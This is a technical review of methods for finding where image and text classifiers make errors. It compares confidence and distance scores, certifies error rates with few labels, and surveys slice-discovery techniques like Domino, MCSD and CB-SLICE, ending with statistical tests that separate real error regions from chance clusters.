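Misclassified images were on average farther from their predicted class, so distance carried some information about errors. But adding it to the two confidence measures lowered AUROC by 0.042, with a 95% interval of 0.035 to 0.049. The effect was worst among the most trusted images, where the number of errors rose from 8 to 34.

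Adding distance made the ranking worse because of the regression's fitted weights. With no weight on distance, the ranking would have stayed about as good as with the two confidence measures alone. The regression fitted the weights on 1,000 images with only 76 errors, and it optimised them for accurate probabilities, not for ranking. Gogulapati suggests that most images had nearly the same very high confidence, so even a little noise from the distance could reorder them. This would explain why the ranking worsened most among the most trusted images, but it has not been tested.

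The distance may also have been poorly suited to the errors. The most common errors were 67 dogs labelled "cat" and 66 cats labelled "dog". An image halfway between the two classes can be just as close to the average cat as an unusual but unmistakable cat is. The Trust Score can separate these cases because it also measures the distance to the nearest other class, but Gogulapati's score uses only the distance to the predicted class.

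### Certifying an error rate with few labels

A good ranking doesn't show how many answers a user can safely accept. Suppose the user wants at most 5% of accepted answers to be wrong. Gogulapati chooses the threshold with a separate set of labelled images:

1. For each score, fix 21 possible thresholds without looking at these labels.
2. For each threshold, count the m labelled images that it accepts and the k errors among them.
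3. Calculate U, the highest error rate that is still consistent with so few errors.
4. Among the thresholds with U no higher than 5%, choose the one that accepts the most images. If there is none, accept nothing.

The bound U solves

P(k or fewer errors among m images, if the error rate is U) = δ′.

Five scores, 21 thresholds and three sample sizes make 315 rules. To keep the chance of any false guarantee below 5%, the method sets δ′ to 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. With 1,000 labels, the best rule based on entropy accepted 846 images with 15 errors, an observed error rate of 1.8%. U was 4.0%, so the rule passed.

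When there are no errors, the bound is U = 1 − δ′^(1/m). A rule must therefore accept at least 171 labelled images without a single error to meet the 5% target. If there is one error, it must accept at least 220. This makes certification difficult with only 250 labels, as the share of test images accepted by the certified rules shows:

| Score | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
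| Entropy | 70.8% | 80.6% | 84.8% |
| Distance | none | none | 62.0% |
| All three | none | 67.7% | 80.6% |

With 1,000 labels, the actual error rate among accepted test images was 2.05% for entropy and 2.21% for the combination of all three. Both are far below the 5% target because the method has to allow for 315 rules at once. At a target of 10%, entropy and the combination accepted almost the same number of images. That target was easy to meet, since the network was wrong on only 7.1% of all test images.

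The contrast at 250 labels depends partly on which images were sampled. The entropy rule accepted about 71% of images, or roughly 177 of the 250, and could have passed only with no errors among them. At the test-set error rate, a sample of that size has no errors only about a third of the time, so another 250 labels could easily have left entropy without a certified rule as well. For distance, the chance of a sample with no errors is only around 2%, so the direction of the result is credible.

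The guarantee covers only the average error rate on accepted images from the same source as the labelled ones, so the accepted images can still include an error region.

All of Gogulapati's results come from one training run of one network on one collection of images, and the test images were unaltered and came from the same collection. The distance used is also much simpler than the Mahalanobis distance or a distance to nearest neighbours. The experiment shows that a simple distance can be harmful when few labels are available, but not that every distance is.

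### Evidence for distance

Shin and Kim developed CANARY, which combines confidence with a more carefully chosen distance. They start from the fact that the highest probability is a single number, while the embedding behind it can have hundreds of dimensions (768 in one of their networks). In that network, small changes to an image's embedding in all but one direction leave the highest probability almost the same. These 767 directions could contain more information about errors, though this alone doesn't show that they do.

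To find out which parts of a distance score are useful, researchers varied them and tested each version both alone and combined with confidence. On the same network, comparing an image only with training images from its predicted class, rather than with all training images, raised AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with confidence.

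The confidence score therefore already reflected most of the information in the distances. Training a network separates the classes in its embedding, and the final layer uses that separation to calculate the probabilities. A picture between the dogs and the cats is far from typical dogs, but the network has probably also split its probability between "dog" and "cat". Shin and Kim call this conditional redundancy.

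What remains useful is whether an image is typical of its predicted class in other respects. For example, a drawing could have the features that the network uses to recognize a dog, and so receive high confidence, while the rest of its embedding is unlike that of any dog in the training photographs. CANARY measures this as follows:

1. Take the embeddings of all correctly classified training images and remove the directions in which they vary most, usually 512 of them. What is left is the residual.
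2. For a new image, find the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual in its predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert the confidence score to s_m in the same way, so that low values of both are suspicious.
4. Combine the two as S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r. Choose the weight w that gives the best AUROC on ordinary validation images.

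Suppose an image has typical confidence (s_m = 0.5) but a very unusual residual (s_r = 0.01). If the weight on confidence, w, is 0.8, the image gets the same combined score as one with a typical residual (s_r = 0.5) and s_m = 0.19. If w is 0.95, the equivalent s_m is 0.41. Distance therefore changes the ranking only a little when the weight on confidence is high.

The first step, removing the directions that confidence already covers, may matter little. When they varied the share of directions removed from none to 90% of the embedding, the combined AUROC changed by at most 0.0021, so measuring distance to neighbours in the predicted class in the full embedding would have worked almost as well. The gain seems to depend more on how the method combines the two scores, and on comparing an image with its own predicted class, than on removing those directions.

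Shin and Kim tested five networks trained on ImageNet under 77 conditions each. Of these, 75 were artificial changes such as noise and blur, in 15 kinds and five strengths. The other two were a collection of natural photographs that networks find difficult and a collection of renditions, such as drawings. By excess AURC, CANARY was at least as good as confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations of network and condition. By AUROC, it was at least as good in 379, and its worst loss was 0.0002. The average gains were small:

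| Network | Confidence AUROC, ordinary images | Weight w | Confidence AUROC, changed conditions | CANARY AUROC, changed conditions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.878 | 0.95 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.876 | 0.95 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.871 | 0.80 | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.861 | 0.80 | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.848 | 0.70 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

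A gain of 0.0088 means that about nine more pairs in a thousand are in the correct order. The largest gains were on the renditions, where EfficientNet-B4's score rose from 0.813 to 0.841, or about 28 more pairs in a thousand.

The count of 382 out of 385 overstates the evidence. The same five networks appear throughout, and most conditions are stronger or weaker versions of the same changes to the same pictures, so these are far from 385 independent tests. A weight of 0.95 also makes large losses unlikely, because it keeps the combined ranking close to the confidence ranking. The table shows a more convincing pattern, in which the gain grows steadily as confidence gets worse at ranking ordinary images. This pattern also held between two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final stage of training. The version with the better confidence ranking gained 0.0008, and the other gained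 0.0042.

Results on CIFAR-100 were similar. CANARY raised average AUROC by 0.0045 for one network and 0.0011 for another, but a different distance-based method did better on both. CANARY also can't detect an error if the image is typical of the wrong class in every direction, a limit Shin and Kim acknowledge. The same problem occurs when a network maps wolves and huskies to the same place.

### How both 2026 findings can hold

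In both studies, distance alone was worse than confidence at revealing errors. Adding distance to confidence helped in only one of them, but the studies differ in several ways that could explain this.

Gogulapati measures distance to the average of a class, while Shin and Kim measure distance to individual neighbours within it. A class can contain several distinct groups, such as dogs seen from the front and dogs seen from the side, and an ordinary member of any group may be far from the class average.

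How the scores are combined probably matters at least as much. *ShiftGuard* fitted four numbers in its regression from 76 errors, and did not optimize them for ranking. CANARY fits one number, selected for the ranking it produces on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. ViT-B/16 is 84.5% accurate on those images, so it makes about 7,750 errors. If distance doesn't help, CANARY can give nearly all the weight to confidence.

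*ShiftGuard* also had less room for improvement. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.923 there, higher than for any network in the table above. The pattern that Shin and Kim found would predict almost no gain from such a high starting point. That pattern may not hold for a different data set, but even a better distance would probably have made little difference on those images. The test images were also unaltered, while CANARY's largest gains came from pictures that differed clearly from the training photographs.

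A direct test would use CANARY's distance and weighting on the *ShiftGuard* network, with the same 250 to 1,000 labels, on both ordinary and altered images. Until someone runs that test, confidence is the better choice for ranking individual answers when labels are scarce. Distance is worth adding when confidence ranks errors poorly and there are enough labelled errors to choose the weight.

### Looking for errors at equal confidence

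Most of these distance scores don't use the correct/incorrect marks on nearby evaluation inputs, which are the basis of an error map, so their poor results don't show that a map is useless. A developer can test the map by grouping evaluation inputs with similar confidence and checking whether the estimated local error rate r̂(x) separates wrong answers from right ones within each group.

Suppose a classifier assigns confidence between 0.95 and 0.99 to 400 inputs and is wrong on 20 of them. If errors are unrelated to distance, the error rate should be about 5% in every part of this group. But suppose 40 of the inputs lie close together and the classifier is wrong on 12 of them, or 30%, compared with 8 of the other 360, or 2.2%. The local error rate then reveals a concentration of errors in inputs that confidence can hardly distinguish from the rest.

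To measure this over the whole set, the developer calculates the AUROC of r̂(x) in each band, excluding each input from its own neighbourhood. Values close to 0.5 in all bands mean that the map adds little information beyond the classifier's confidence. A value clearly above 0.5 in a high-confidence band means that high-confidence errors tend to occur near one another.

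## How are scattered errors grouped into regions that a person can describe?

An error map gives a local error rate for each input, but acting on the map requires knowing what the inputs with high rates have in common. For example, some chest X-ray classifiers for collapsed lungs learned to rely on the presence of a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, so they often miss the condition in patients who don't have a drain yet. A good map would give these patients' X-rays high error rates, but it wouldn't show that they all lack a drain, and the hospital's data may have no column for drains. Without knowing that the drain is what's missing, nobody can tell which X-rays to collect, when to warn a radiologist, or what to repair.

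*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the slice discovery problem. Given a trained classifier and a labelled evaluation set, the task is to find groups of inputs that are both error-prone and coherent, meaning that their members share something a person who knows the subject would recognize. Each condition is easy to meet alone. The set of all errors has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing else in common. The set of all X-rays of women is coherent, but the classifier may do about as well on it as on other X-rays.

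Formally, group membership is a function ψ(x, y) of the input x and its correct answer y, so a group can be "collapsed lungs without a drain". A developer can use this group to decide which X-rays to collect. It is less useful for warning a radiologist, who doesn't yet know whether the lung has collapsed. The radiologist can check for a drain in advance, but most X-rays without one probably show lungs that haven't collapsed, which the classifier classifies correctly.

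### Clustering in an embedding

One could cluster the evaluation inputs by their embeddings and then look up the error rate of each cluster. But a cluster of snowy photographs may contain both wolves that the classifier gets wrong and dogs that it gets right. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoid this with a mixture model that considers an input's position, correct answer and predicted answer together. Each group j has a share πⱼ of the inputs, a normal distribution N with centre μⱼ and covariance Σⱼ in the embedding, and two lists of frequencies. Pⱼ gives the frequency of each correct class in the group, and Qⱼ the frequency of each predicted class. The fit maximizes the log-likelihood

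ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ πⱼ · N(zᵢ; μⱼ, Σⱼ) · Pⱼ(yᵢ)^γ · Qⱼ(ŷᵢ)^γ,

where zᵢ is the embedding of input i, yᵢ its correct answer and ŷᵢ the classifier's answer. The setting γ controls how much the two answers count compared with position.

The method has five steps:

1. Embed all inputs with a model such as CLIP, which places pictures and text in the same space.
2. Choose starting values for the groups.
3. For each input, calculate the product inside the inner sum for every group. Its probability of belonging to a group is that group's product divided by the total.
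4. Re-estimate each group's share, centre, covariance and frequencies, weighting every input by its probability of belonging. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the likelihood stops rising.
5. Find a phrase that describes each group.

Suppose group A holds 90% of the inputs, mostly correctly classified dogs, and group B holds 10%, mostly cats that the classifier calls "dog". In A, 2% of the inputs are cats, and the classifier predicts "dog" for 98% of the inputs. In B, 95% are cats, and it predicts "dog" for 90%. A picture of a cat that the classifier calls "dog" lies where the density of A is three times that of B. The probability that this picture belongs to B is 4% with γ = 0, 62% with γ = 1 and 99% with γ = 2.

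When γ is very high, each group consists of inputs with the same correct class and the same predicted class, so any two cats called "dog" end up together however different they look. A very low γ gives ordinary clusters formed without regard to the errors. The right value also depends on the embedding. With 512 dimensions, position contributes 512 terms to the log-likelihood, while the correct and predicted classes contribute one each, so γ may have to be well above 1.

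The likelihood favours groups with uniform answers and predictions, whether or not the predictions are correct. A group of dogs classified as "dog" fits just as well as a group of cats classified as "dog", so the developer has to pick out the groups with high error rates afterwards. To place a new input whose answer is unknown, the developer can leave out the factor Pⱼ(yᵢ). Correctly classified dogs may then also fall into group B, which lowers its error rate.

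InfEmbed is another clustering method.

### Searching a neighbourhood graph

A normal distribution describes an elliptical cloud, but similar inputs can also form a curve. In photographs of a face that slowly turns from left to right, each picture resembles the next, yet the two profiles look very different. The average position of such a group can lie in an empty part of the embedding. The group's variance, the average squared straight-line distance from that position, is large even if the curve is thin. For example, points spread evenly along a half circle have the same variance as points that evenly fill a disc about 9% wider than the full circle. A search for low variance would therefore add unrelated inputs from the hollow of the curve before similar ones from its ends.

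*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* presents a method, MCSD, that measures closeness along a graph. The graph links each input to its k nearest neighbours, with qᵢⱼ = 1 if j is one of the k nearest neighbours of i and 0 otherwise. The manifold compactness of a group S is

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S.

The score is the average number of a member's k neighbours that also belong to the group. A long curve of closely spaced points scores nearly k, because the distance between its ends doesn't affect the score.

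MCSD gives each input a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and solves

maximize Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn.

Here lᵢ is the classifier's loss on input i. The first sum favours errors, the second favours linked inputs, and λ sets the balance between them. The user also chooses α, the largest share of the n inputs that the group may contain. The αn inputs with the largest weights form the group. The user can then remove them and run the search again to find another group.

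Adding an input never lowers the objective, so the group always reaches the maximum size. The search therefore adds inputs from outside the real error region if that region is smaller than the maximum, and returns only part of the region if it is larger.

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* supports its measure with a comparison on celebrity portraits. Narrowing a group by an attribute should make it more coherent and so lower its variance, but variance rose from 36.2 for all blond people to 39.6 for blond men. Manifold compactness increased with every such narrowing, for example from 0.35 for all blond people to 0.38 for blond women. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because each score was based on the links among 150 pictures drawn from the group. If the graph covers the whole collection, as the definition implies, a picture's neighbours are more likely to be in the sample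 when the group is small, so narrowing a group raises its score almost automatically.

The groups that MCSD found are more persuasive. The search ran separately on the inputs of each correct class:

| Inputs | Overall accuracy | Accuracy in the group found | What its members seemed to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blond people | 76.4% | 33.8% | Men |
| People who are not blond | 98.2% | 75.7% | Women in vintage-style pictures |
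| X-rays of ill patients | 45.5% | 31.5% | Frontal view |
| X-rays of healthy patients | 91.0% | 63.3% | Left side view |
| Toxic comments | 61.2% | 25.2% | Positive attitude to minorities |

Domino's group of blond people had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but only somewhat more than half of its sampled pictures showed men. However, the descriptions in the table are based on few examples. The main comparison shows five pictures per group, and a group whose five pictures all show men could have a true share of men as low as 57%.

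Because MCSD uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. When applied to a program that finds pedestrians in street scenes, MCSD returned a group of night scenes. The program's average precision, which is higher when it finds more pedestrians with fewer false alarms, was 53.8% in this group and 71.4% overall.

### Rules and boxes on named features

When the inputs have named attributes, a search can return a description directly. Torgo, Azevedo and Areosa (2021), in *Beyond Average Performance*, extend the idea behind Bay and Pazzani's rules. They use cross-validation to get a prediction for every record, and label it as correct or as a particular type of error. They divide each numerical attribute into five ranges and search for rules (combinations of conditions on the attributes) that cover at least 1% of the records. A χ² test compares the mix of correct answers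 and error types under each rule with the mix in the whole data set. They keep a longer rule only if its p-value is lower than that of every shorter rule it contains.

The test looks at the whole mix, so it can also detect groups with ordinary accuracy but unusual errors, or groups where the classifier does especially well. On census data like those Bay and Pazzani used, one rule concerned people with doctorates. The last row below is not among the published rules but follows from the two rows above it:

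| Group | People | Correct | Low income predicted as high | High income predicted as low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 32,561 | 85.1% | 4.8% | 10.0% |
| Doctorate | 413 | 72.6% | 14.5% | 12.8% |
| Men with a doctorate | 326 | 75.5% | 15.0% | 9.5% |
| Women with a doctorate | 87 | about 62% | about 13% | about 25% |

Torgo and colleagues note that the network overestimates the incomes of men with doctorates slightly more often than those of all people with doctorates. The larger problem is that about a quarter of the women with doctorates earn a high income but the network predicts a low one. The search couldn't return this group because it required at least 1% of the records, or 326 people, and there are only 87 women with doctorates. A minimum size excludes many rules that arise by chance, but it also hides small error regions. In small data sets, a 1% minimum hardly limits the search,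 and some of the published rules for a breast cancer data set cover just three patients.

Torgo and colleagues also plot the errors against one attribute at a time. In another set of breast tumour data, a simple classifier missed cancers only among samples with the lowest score for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cell nucleus. That score alone is a poor warning, because 426 of the 675 samples have it and the classifier was wrong on only four of them. One rule covers the 350 of these samples that also have the lowest score for bare nuclei, and all the classifiers were right on those. The four errors must therefore be among the other 76 or so, where the error rate is about 5%, compared with about 1% across all 426.

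A program can also find a plot that makes the region visible, so that experts can identify it themselves. *Finding Meaningful Gaps to Guide Data Acquisition for a Radiation Adjudication System* (Gisolfi, Fiterau and Dubrawski, 2015) applies this approach to a classifier that checks radiation alarms at border crossings. Many alarms come from harmless cargo such as ceramics or cat litter. Real threats are rare, so the training data contain simulated ones, and the simulations can leave gaps. The program searches all pairs and triples of features for a plot in which errors and correct answers separate. In one version, the boundary must be a straight line, because people find regular shapes easier to fill with new data.

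The program can also compare training and test data directly. One plot showed the test data as a shifted copy of the training data, and the engineers traced the shift to a single number that had changed between two versions of the simulation.

To test whether filling a gap helps, Gisolfi and colleagues removed the training samples in one area of a two-feature plot. A classifier trained on the rest was 75.0% accurate. Their program found the gap, and restoring the samples raised accuracy to 75.7%. A classifier trained on a random subset of the original data reached 75.2%. The gain is small, and this was an easy test for a program that searches such plots, because the gap was made in one. A region that depends on five features at once may not be visible in any of these plots. The number of plots also grows quickly with the number of features, and 50 features give 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

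### One set of errors, three reports

Consider an invented classifier that decides from a photograph whether a gate is open or closed. It is wrong on 26 of 200 photographs, or 13%:

| Time | Photographs | Closed gate called open | Open gate called closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:00 | 20 | 0 | 12 |
| 06:00–12:00 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 12:00–18:00 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
| 18:00–21:00 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 21:00–24:00 | 10 | 0 | 6 |

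The light changes gradually and returns to the same state each day, so the photographs form a ring in the embedding.

With a fairly high γ, a mixture model separates the errors by type. One group contains the six closed gates that the classifier called open in the early evening, perhaps because of headlights. Another contains the 18 open gates that it called closed later in the night. If γ is very high, the two daytime errors join the second group because they are also open gates that it called closed.

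A graph search with α = 20% returns a single group, the 40 photographs taken between 18:00 and 06:00, of which 24 (60%) are misclassified. If k = 5 and the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a correctly classified night photograph adds about ten links to the group, five in each direction, while an isolated daytime error adds one unit of loss. Any λ above about 0.1 therefore favours the night photograph.

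A rule search on the hour finds two regions, "before 06:00" and "18:00 or later", each with 12 errors in 20 photographs. The search splits the night in two only because the hour resets to zero at midnight. If the developer adds the attribute "hours from noon", the single rule "six or more" covers the whole night.

All three reports are correct. Either the graph's group or the rules are enough to decide when a guard should check the gate. The mixture is more useful for a repair, because headlights and darkness need different fixes.

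### Concepts, hypotheses and a person's answers

Recent methods bring human concepts into the search itself. *CB-SLICE* requires a classifier that works from named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake". For each concept, the method calculates how much the classifier's answer depends on it:

T = (1 − c) · D(p₀, p) + c · D(p₁, p).

Here c is the predicted probability that the concept is present, p holds the predicted class probabilities, and p₀ and p₁ are what those class probabilities would be with the concept set to absent and present, respectively. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The method keeps the concepts with the highest average T among the errors in each class and clusters the errors by their scores on those concepts. To name a group, it changes one concept at a time and finds the concepts that most affect which group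 an input belongs to.

The names can point to a cause. In one group, the classifier labelled land birds as water birds because it wrongly scored them as medium-sized, and about 94% of medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. In other groups, the classifier scored every concept correctly, but the combination was rare. For example, about 1.5% of the men in the data were blond without a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women. The remedy for the first kind of error is to recognise size better, and the remedy for the second is to add more pictures of the rare combination.

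*CB-SLICE* compared the method with Domino on four data sets with known weak groups. The table gives the share of inputs that belonged to the right known group, among the ten inputs ranked highest in each discovered group and in the whole discovered group:

| Data set | Domino, top ten | CB-SLICE, top ten | Domino, whole group | CB-SLICE, whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
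| Celebrity portraits | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

The concept lists included the attributes behind the known weaknesses, such as the background of the bird pictures, so the method only had to pick them out. The method also clusters only errors, so correctly classified inputs don't dilute its groups as they do Domino's. This means a group has no error rate unless the developer also assigns the correctly classified inputs to the groups.

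Object detectors present a different difficulty, because one photograph can contain twenty objects and the detector may miss only one. *GH-ESD* describes a method that starts from written hypotheses about single objects, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model writes some from general knowledge and others from captions of the images. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, then looks at each object and gives a match score

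c = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no)),

where z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no". If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as c rises. The method sorts the objects with c above 0.5, fits a line to the errors in each of a series of overlapping windows, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. One window with a few badly placed errors can be enough, so this is a lenient test. A stricter version based on rank correlation did about equally well.

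The method kept the description "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks". It rejected "very distant cars" because errors did not rise steadily with the match score. On a benchmark of weaknesses that three researchers defined, 73% of the top ten objects in the method's groups were correctly placed. The figure was 63% for HiBug2, which combines short tags such as "occluded". The benchmark replaced all errors outside the defined groups with correct answers, so stray errors couldn't mislead either method.

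The hypotheses were also much easier to read through. There were 102 of them, compared with 3,666 tag combinations from HiBug2, and 74% were relevant to a known weakness, compared with 36% of the tag combinations. The same language model wrote the hypotheses and judged relevance, which may have favoured the hypotheses. In a repair experiment that didn't depend on that judgement, further training on all images with bicycles raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images of bicycles partly hidden by people raised it to 33.6.

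A person can also decide what belongs in a group. In active slice discovery, someone confirms a few members, and a program trains a small classifier to recognize the rest. The program then picks the input whose membership is least certain, the person says whether it belongs, and the program retrains the classifier. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, simulated this with online comments from a toxicity data set, using existing labels in place of a person's answers.

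With 250 answers, about 2% of the 12,504 available, a neural network recognized members of a group called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. Other combinations of classifier and text features were less accurate even when given more answers. For example, one reached 83.0% with 1,000 and another 81.0% with 3,500. Groups defined by identity, such as "female" or "christian", needed only a few hundred answers, probably because their members share words. For some groups defined by readers' reactions, such as "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 answers.

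Accuracy is a weak measure here because a program that always answers "no" is 80% accurate when 80% of comments lie outside the group. Zhang and colleagues also report the highest test accuracy that each combination reached, so the results look somewhat better than a user could expect. Since the groups were known in advance, the experiment measures how much effort a person needs to mark out a group they already have in mind. It doesn't test whether the method can find a new one.

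All these methods need the classifier's predictions or losses. They differ in what else they need and what they return:

| Source | What else it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Eyuboglu and colleagues | Correct answers, an embedding shared with text, a list of phrases | Groups with membership probabilities and ranked phrases |
| *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* | Correct answers, an embedding, a group size | One list of inputs per run, without a description |
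| Torgo and colleagues | Correct answers, named attributes | Rules with the mix of errors under each |
| Gisolfi and colleagues | Correct answers, named attributes, an expert to read the plots | Plots of two or three features |
| *CB-SLICE* | Correct answers, concept labels, a classifier built on concepts | Groups of errors with named concepts |
| *GH-ESD* | Correct answers and positions for every object, two large AI models | Written hypotheses with a match score for every object |
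| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers, hundreds of yes/no answers about membership | A classifier that recognizes members |

### From a region to a description

Clustering and graph methods produce groups that someone must then describe, whereas rules and hypotheses start with a description that determines the members. Eyuboglu and colleagues generate descriptions automatically, using the shared embedding of pictures and text. They average the embeddings of the group's members and subtract the average embedding of the group's most common class. For a group of dogs in snow, this removes most of what is typical of dogs and leaves what is unusual about these pictures. They then take the dot product of the result with the embedding of each of several thousand phrases and return the phrase with the highest value.

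In tests on natural images with known groups, the correct name or a synonym ranked first for 35% to 41% of the groups, depending on the type of fault, and in the top ten for 49% to 57%. Some phrase always ranks first, even if the group's members have nothing in common, so a fluent description is not evidence that the group is coherent.

A phrase can also be misleading. *CB-SLICE* reports a group of misclassified women that Domino's describer labelled "man" and another tool labelled "native". Domino hadn't found this group itself, which may have put its describer at a disadvantage. For the toxic comments in the MCSD experiments, the researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from the group and ten from the whole class, asked for the main difference, and checked the answer against the comments. Ten comments can suggest a description but are too few to show how many of the group's members it fits.

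Even an accurate description can cover many inputs outside the region. Let A be the region found and D the set of all inputs that match the description. If a share s of D lies in A, the error rate of D is

r(D) = s · r(D ∩ A) + (1 − s) · r(D outside A).

Suppose someone describes the 40 night photographs of the gate as "dark photographs". If 20 daytime photographs taken in storms are also dark, and the classifier is right on all of them, the description covers 60 photographs with 24 errors. Its error rate is 40%, compared with 60% for the night photographs alone, and a third of new "dark photographs" would probably be of a kind the classifier already handles well.

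The same thing happens with real groups. "Land birds on water" is a standard description of a weak group in the bird pictures, but the classifiers in *CB-SLICE* got about 80% of them right. "Frontal view" fits the low-accuracy group of X-rays from ill patients, but it is also the most common view of the chest. Accuracy on all frontal X-rays of ill patients is therefore probably much closer to the overall 45.5% than to the group's 31.5%.

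A rule can also cover too much on new data, even if it describes the region exactly in the data used to find it. If all the gate photographs come from December, the rule "18:00 or later" will include bright evenings in June.

A developer can measure the difference by testing the description on a new labelled set. Someone who can't see which answers were wrong marks the inputs that match the description, and the developer calculates the error rate among them. If that rate is well below the original region's, the description needs another condition. For the gate, "dark photographs taken between 18:00 and 06:00" excludes the daytime storms and brings the error rate back to about 60%.

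## How can one tell a real error region from a chance cluster?

Even if a classifier's errors were scattered at random, some would land close together. A search over many regions finds these clusters because it returns the regions with the highest measured error rates, and many of those rates are high partly by chance. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A search that returns only the other 10% makes it look as if the classifier always fails on such pictures.

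### How many bad neighbourhoods does chance produce?

In the invented evaluation set of 2,000 inputs with an overall error rate of 8%, one neighbourhood of 25 contained 7 errors. If the errors were scattered at random, the probability of 7 or more in a given neighbourhood would be

P(7 or more) = Σ C(25, j) · 0.08ʲ · 0.92²⁵⁻ʲ, summed over j from 7 to 25,

which is about 0.28%. For a neighbourhood chosen in advance, that would be strong evidence of a real region. But there are 2,000 neighbourhoods, one around each input, and 2,000 × 0.28% is about 5.5. Chance alone therefore produces 5 or 6 neighbourhoods this bad on average.

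Neighbourhoods overlap, since two inputs that lie close together share most of their neighbours. If one has 7 errors around it, the other probably has nearly as many. This doesn't change the average count, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages whether or not its parts are related. It does change how much the count varies, as two extreme arrangements show:

| Arrangement | Average count | Chance that the count is zero | Usual count otherwise |
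|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 unrelated neighbourhoods | 5.5 | 0.4% | 2 to 10 |
| 80 separate groups of 25 inputs, with one shared neighbourhood per group | 5.5 | 80% | 25 |

Real evaluation sets fall between these two cases. A developer may see no bad neighbourhoods, or may see 15 in one place that look convincingly like an error region. Those 15 contain largely the same errors, so they provide little more evidence than one would.

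Selection also exaggerates the error rates of real error regions. Suppose a region has a true error rate of 20%, and the search reports any region with at least 7 errors in 25 samples. The search will report this region 22% of the time, and its measured error rate in those cases will average 31%.

### Confirming a region on fresh labels

The most direct test is to measure the region's error rate again on labelled inputs that were not used in the search. The developer first defines the region, for example as all inputs within a certain distance of a certain point, and then labels new inputs that fall inside it. A region that ranked high in the search only by chance is unlikely to have the same high error rate on the new inputs.

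Here is how well different numbers of fresh labels separate a region with the ordinary error rate of 8% from one with a rate of 28%:

| Fresh labels in the region | Errors needed to confirm it | An 8% region passes | A 28% region passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4.0% | 56% |
| 25 | 5 | 4.5% | 87% |
| 40 | 7 | 3.8% | 96% |

About 40 labels are therefore enough to keep both kinds of mistake below 5%. Smaller differences need far more labels, about 400 to separate 8% from 13% as reliably. If the developer wants to confirm 20 regions and keep the chance of any false confirmation at 5%, each region needs just under 70 labels. A confirmed region's error rate can still be very uncertain. With 7 errors in 40 labels, the Wilson interval runs from 9% to 32%.

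The neighbourhood of 25 holds only 1.25% of the inputs, so a developer who labelled inputs at random would have to label about 3,200 to get 40 from the region. But the developer can search the unlabelled inputs for 40 in the region and label only those. This does not work for a group defined partly by the correct answer, such as "collapsed lungs without a drain".

If no new inputs are available, the developer has to set some labelled ones aside before the search. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) divides each data set into four equal parts, for training, searching, testing significance and a final evaluation. It searches for combinations of attributes for which a classifier ranks the two classes unusually badly or well. Setting data aside weakens the search, because with half as many inputs, a neighbourhood of 25 has to extend farther.

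### Correcting for the number of regions searched

A developer can also use all the labels in the search and require stronger evidence for each region. *FreaAI* (2021) uses the hypergeometric distribution to calculate the probability that a random draw from the test set, of the same size as the region, would contain so few correct answers. On its own, this p-value doesn't account for the other regions the search examined.

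The simplest way to allow for many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk by the number of tests. Gogulapati's certificates, for example, divide a 5% risk among 315 rules. With 2,000 neighbourhoods, each p-value must be below 0.000025 (0.05/2,000), so a neighbourhood of 25 samples needs at least 10 errors to pass. The correction would miss most regions with a true error rate of 28%, because 25 samples from such a region would include 10 or more errors only about 13% of the time.

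The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient because it limits the false discovery rate, the average share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest i for which

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ i · q/m,

and reports the first i regions, where q is the share of false findings the developer will accept. Its guarantee covers unrelated tests and some kinds of related ones. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, which holds however the tests are related. It divides q by a further 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 8.2 for 2,000 tests.

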